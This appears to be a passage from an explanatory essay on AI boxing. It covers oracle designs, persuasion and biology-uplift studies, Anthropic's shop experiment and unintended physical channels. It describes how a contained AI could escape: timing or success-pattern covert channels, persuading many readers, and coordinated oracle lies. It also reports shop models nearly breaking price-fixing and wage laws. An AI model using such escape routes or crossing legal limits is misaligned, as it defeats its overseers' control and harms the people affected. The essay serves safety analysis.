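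| Output | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| A lamp that lights for a valid proof | 1 |
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 1.6 |
| A probability to three figures | about 10 |
| A page of 500 words | about 3,000 |
| Six replies of 300 words each | about 11,000 |

The last two rows assume six characters per word, including the space, and one bit per character, which is roughly Claude Shannon's estimate for English. The bit figure is low because readers can guess many of the letters.

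A channel of b bits can carry 2ᵇ different messages, so a system can use it to choose between at most 2ᵇ effects. This doesn't limit how large the effects are. A smoke alarm has one bit of output and can empty a skyscraper, because people have agreed in advance what to do when it sounds. The alarm can't make them do something unrelated, such as withdraw their savings from the bank.

Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that the system can't use to manipulate its operators but that carries information important enough to change large events. The entry suggests that people might safely learn from a boxed system whether chosen theorems have proofs, but adds that nobody knows how to save the world with that knowledge.

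Repeated use also lets a narrow channel carry more information. An operator who asks about 1,900 questions and gets "yes", "no" or "undetermined" each time can receive as much information as a page of text. Even with the lamp, a system that can prove all of a hundred submitted theorems can choose which ones to prove, and the pattern of successes and failures then carries up to 100 bits, enough for a short sentence. Somebody would still have to notice and decode the pattern. The system could also send information by varying how long it takes over each proof, so it would be safer for the operators to look at the lamp only at a fixed time.

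The sceptics are nearly right about a system whose only output is the lamp, since it could hardly raise money or find allies. But this limit comes from the narrow output its operators chose, and the same program would have far more influence through a text window.

### Systems that only answer questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine a compromise called Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives arguments on both sides.

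One argument in favour is that physical barriers work against a system with no limbs, however clever it is. It might find a flaw in an advanced electronic lock, but it can't break through a wall. If its makers also deny it any manufacturing machinery, its main way out is to persuade people to help.

Another argument is that people could agree on what a safe oracle is. Democrats, libertarians and religious groups would each want an AI that acts in the world to have their own values, but they could all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper argues that a safe oracle should therefore be much easier to specify than a safe AI that acts in the world.

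Operators can also check an oracle's answers. The paper proposes asking only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, then testing a random sample after the system has answered. If a thousand sampled answers are all right, the operators can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all the answers are wrong. That is reassuring if each error does only a little harm, but if one answer in a set of 10,000 is a trap, a random check of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

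A further check is to put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate. To get away with a lie, they would all have to tell the same one. If two oracles each chose at random from 1,000 plausible lies, they would match about once in a thousand times. Language models trained on much the same text may choose less independently and so match more often.

The arguments against oracles mostly concern how their output affects the reader. An oracle could offer a technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful that nobody dares to turn it off. It could also steer people through what its answers say, even if each one is short. Some designs try to remove the incentive to steer people by having the system choose every answer as if nobody would ever read it. The answers can still be accurate, but the system doesn't choose them for their effect on the reader.

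### Can text change what people do?

For years, the best-known evidence that a boxed system could persuade someone to release it came from a role-playing game in which Yudkowsky played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper. According to the companion paper, gatekeepers got 10 dollars if they kept him in, and three out of five let him out. He never published the conversations, and the gatekeepers knew that letting him out would do no real harm, so the games are weak evidence about actual operators.

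There is now much better evidence on persuasion by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a language model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows the average shift each group of human persuaders achieved, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI models shifted people.

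| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, they also practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

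The AI's lead seems to come from saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and delays, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and they only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate.

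Operators could restrict a boxed system in the same way, but this might help less than they expect. The limits cut replies to less than a fifth of their length and made them much slower, yet the models kept about 70 per cent of their effect (roughly 9.6 points instead of 13.8).

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and they increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p, more than three times as much.

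Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An effect that lasts a few minutes is enough if the system needs someone to plug in a cable, but to keep an ally for years, it would have to keep talking to them.

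Giving away 21p is also a much smaller step than breaking a security rule. The participants had signed up for a paid conversation, whereas an operator may have been trained in what to refuse and could lose their job by giving in. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuasive skill doesn't guarantee a system access to the people it is supposed to persuade.

The number of people who read a boxed system's output may therefore matter more than the number of bits it outputs. Suppose each reader has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing to some request. With one operator, the system will probably fail. With 100 readers who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 the system is almost certain to succeed. Hundreds of millions of people talk to ordinary chatbots every week, so limiting a system to a single trained operator is a real restriction, even if the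 box lets through as much text as the operator can read.

### From advice to a working experiment

A person who agrees to help may still be unable to do what the system suggests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much a model's advice helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use leading language models of the time with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

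The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

A difference of one person is too small to show whether AI help made success more or less likely. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate (95 per cent confidence interval). The researchers calculated that a trial this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had expected many more people to succeed, as had the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed, who predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

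The advice seemed to help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely than the others to reach the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Using pooled data from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

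When participants had to choose pieces of DNA to join together, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI sent in their first orders sooner than those without it, but the two groups' orders were right about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description.

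If a boxed system persuades half its readers to try a task at which one beginner in 20 succeeds, only one reader in 40 will produce the result. A skilled reader would have better odds, being able to spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. In the GPT-5 protein trial, for example, the model's designs went to robots and trained staff. The operator of a boxed system is more likely to be an engineer than a beginner, at least for work on computers. The models in Hong's trial are also more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a current one.

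### A shop with human hands

A model that depends on people for physical work also has to make good decisions over a long period. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. When the fridge needed filling, it messaged Andon Labs, whose staff came and filled it. The staff also posed as the wholesalers, without telling the model.

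The shop lost money, although the model had enough people to do the physical work. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and for a while told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also once promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

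Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, such as a record of each item's cost. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. An AI "chief executive", added to impose discipline, was much less useful, approving about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

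People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved purchases. They also had to keep the models from breaking the law. In one case, the models were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such deals. In another, the shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

The experiment is some evidence against the sceptics' point about hands. Lacking a body barely held the shop back, because people were willing to do what the model asked. Poor judgement held it back much more, and newer models and better procedures improved that within months. But Anthropic had arranged the helpers in advance, so the model never had to recruit any. The customers were also better at influencing the model than it was at influencing them. Anthropic suspects that the models gave in so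 often because their training had made them eager to help. A system with different training might bargain harder. The model could also search the web, so it wasn't boxed.

### The box on paper and the box as built

A real machine may also have channels that its designers didn't intend. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program modelled on evolution repeatedly rewired a set of transistors, keeping the versions that came closest to producing a steady, oscillating signal. Some of the successful circuits worked as radios and picked up the signal from nearby computers instead of generating it, a possibility the designers hadn't considered.

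The program kept whatever scored well, and radio waves happened to be present. The circuits had no plan to get around a restriction. The radio waves were also an input, so this isn't a case of a system acting on the outside world. A metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, one of the precautions in the paper on oracles, would have cut off the signal, but an engineer would think to add one only after realising that radio was a possible channel.

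Fox gives a theoretical example of the same problem. A program that never outputs a certain secret is changed so that it first writes the secret in its memory, erases it, and then runs as before. Both versions give the same output for every input, but anyone who can watch the memory will learn the secret from the altered one. A description of a box that lists only the official inputs and outputs would be the same for both versions.

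Fox uses this example to dispute a 2021 argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it is safely contained. Their proof applies to properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. Fox thinks containment also depends on how the program runs, so he considers the question open. Either way, engineers need to understand their particular machine, including any channels nobody has listed, rather than find a procedure that works for every program.

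In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents under test had reached outside systems. Those agents had tools and their isolation was faulty, so the incidents are evidence about whether isolation works in practice, but not about what a system could do from inside a box that worked.
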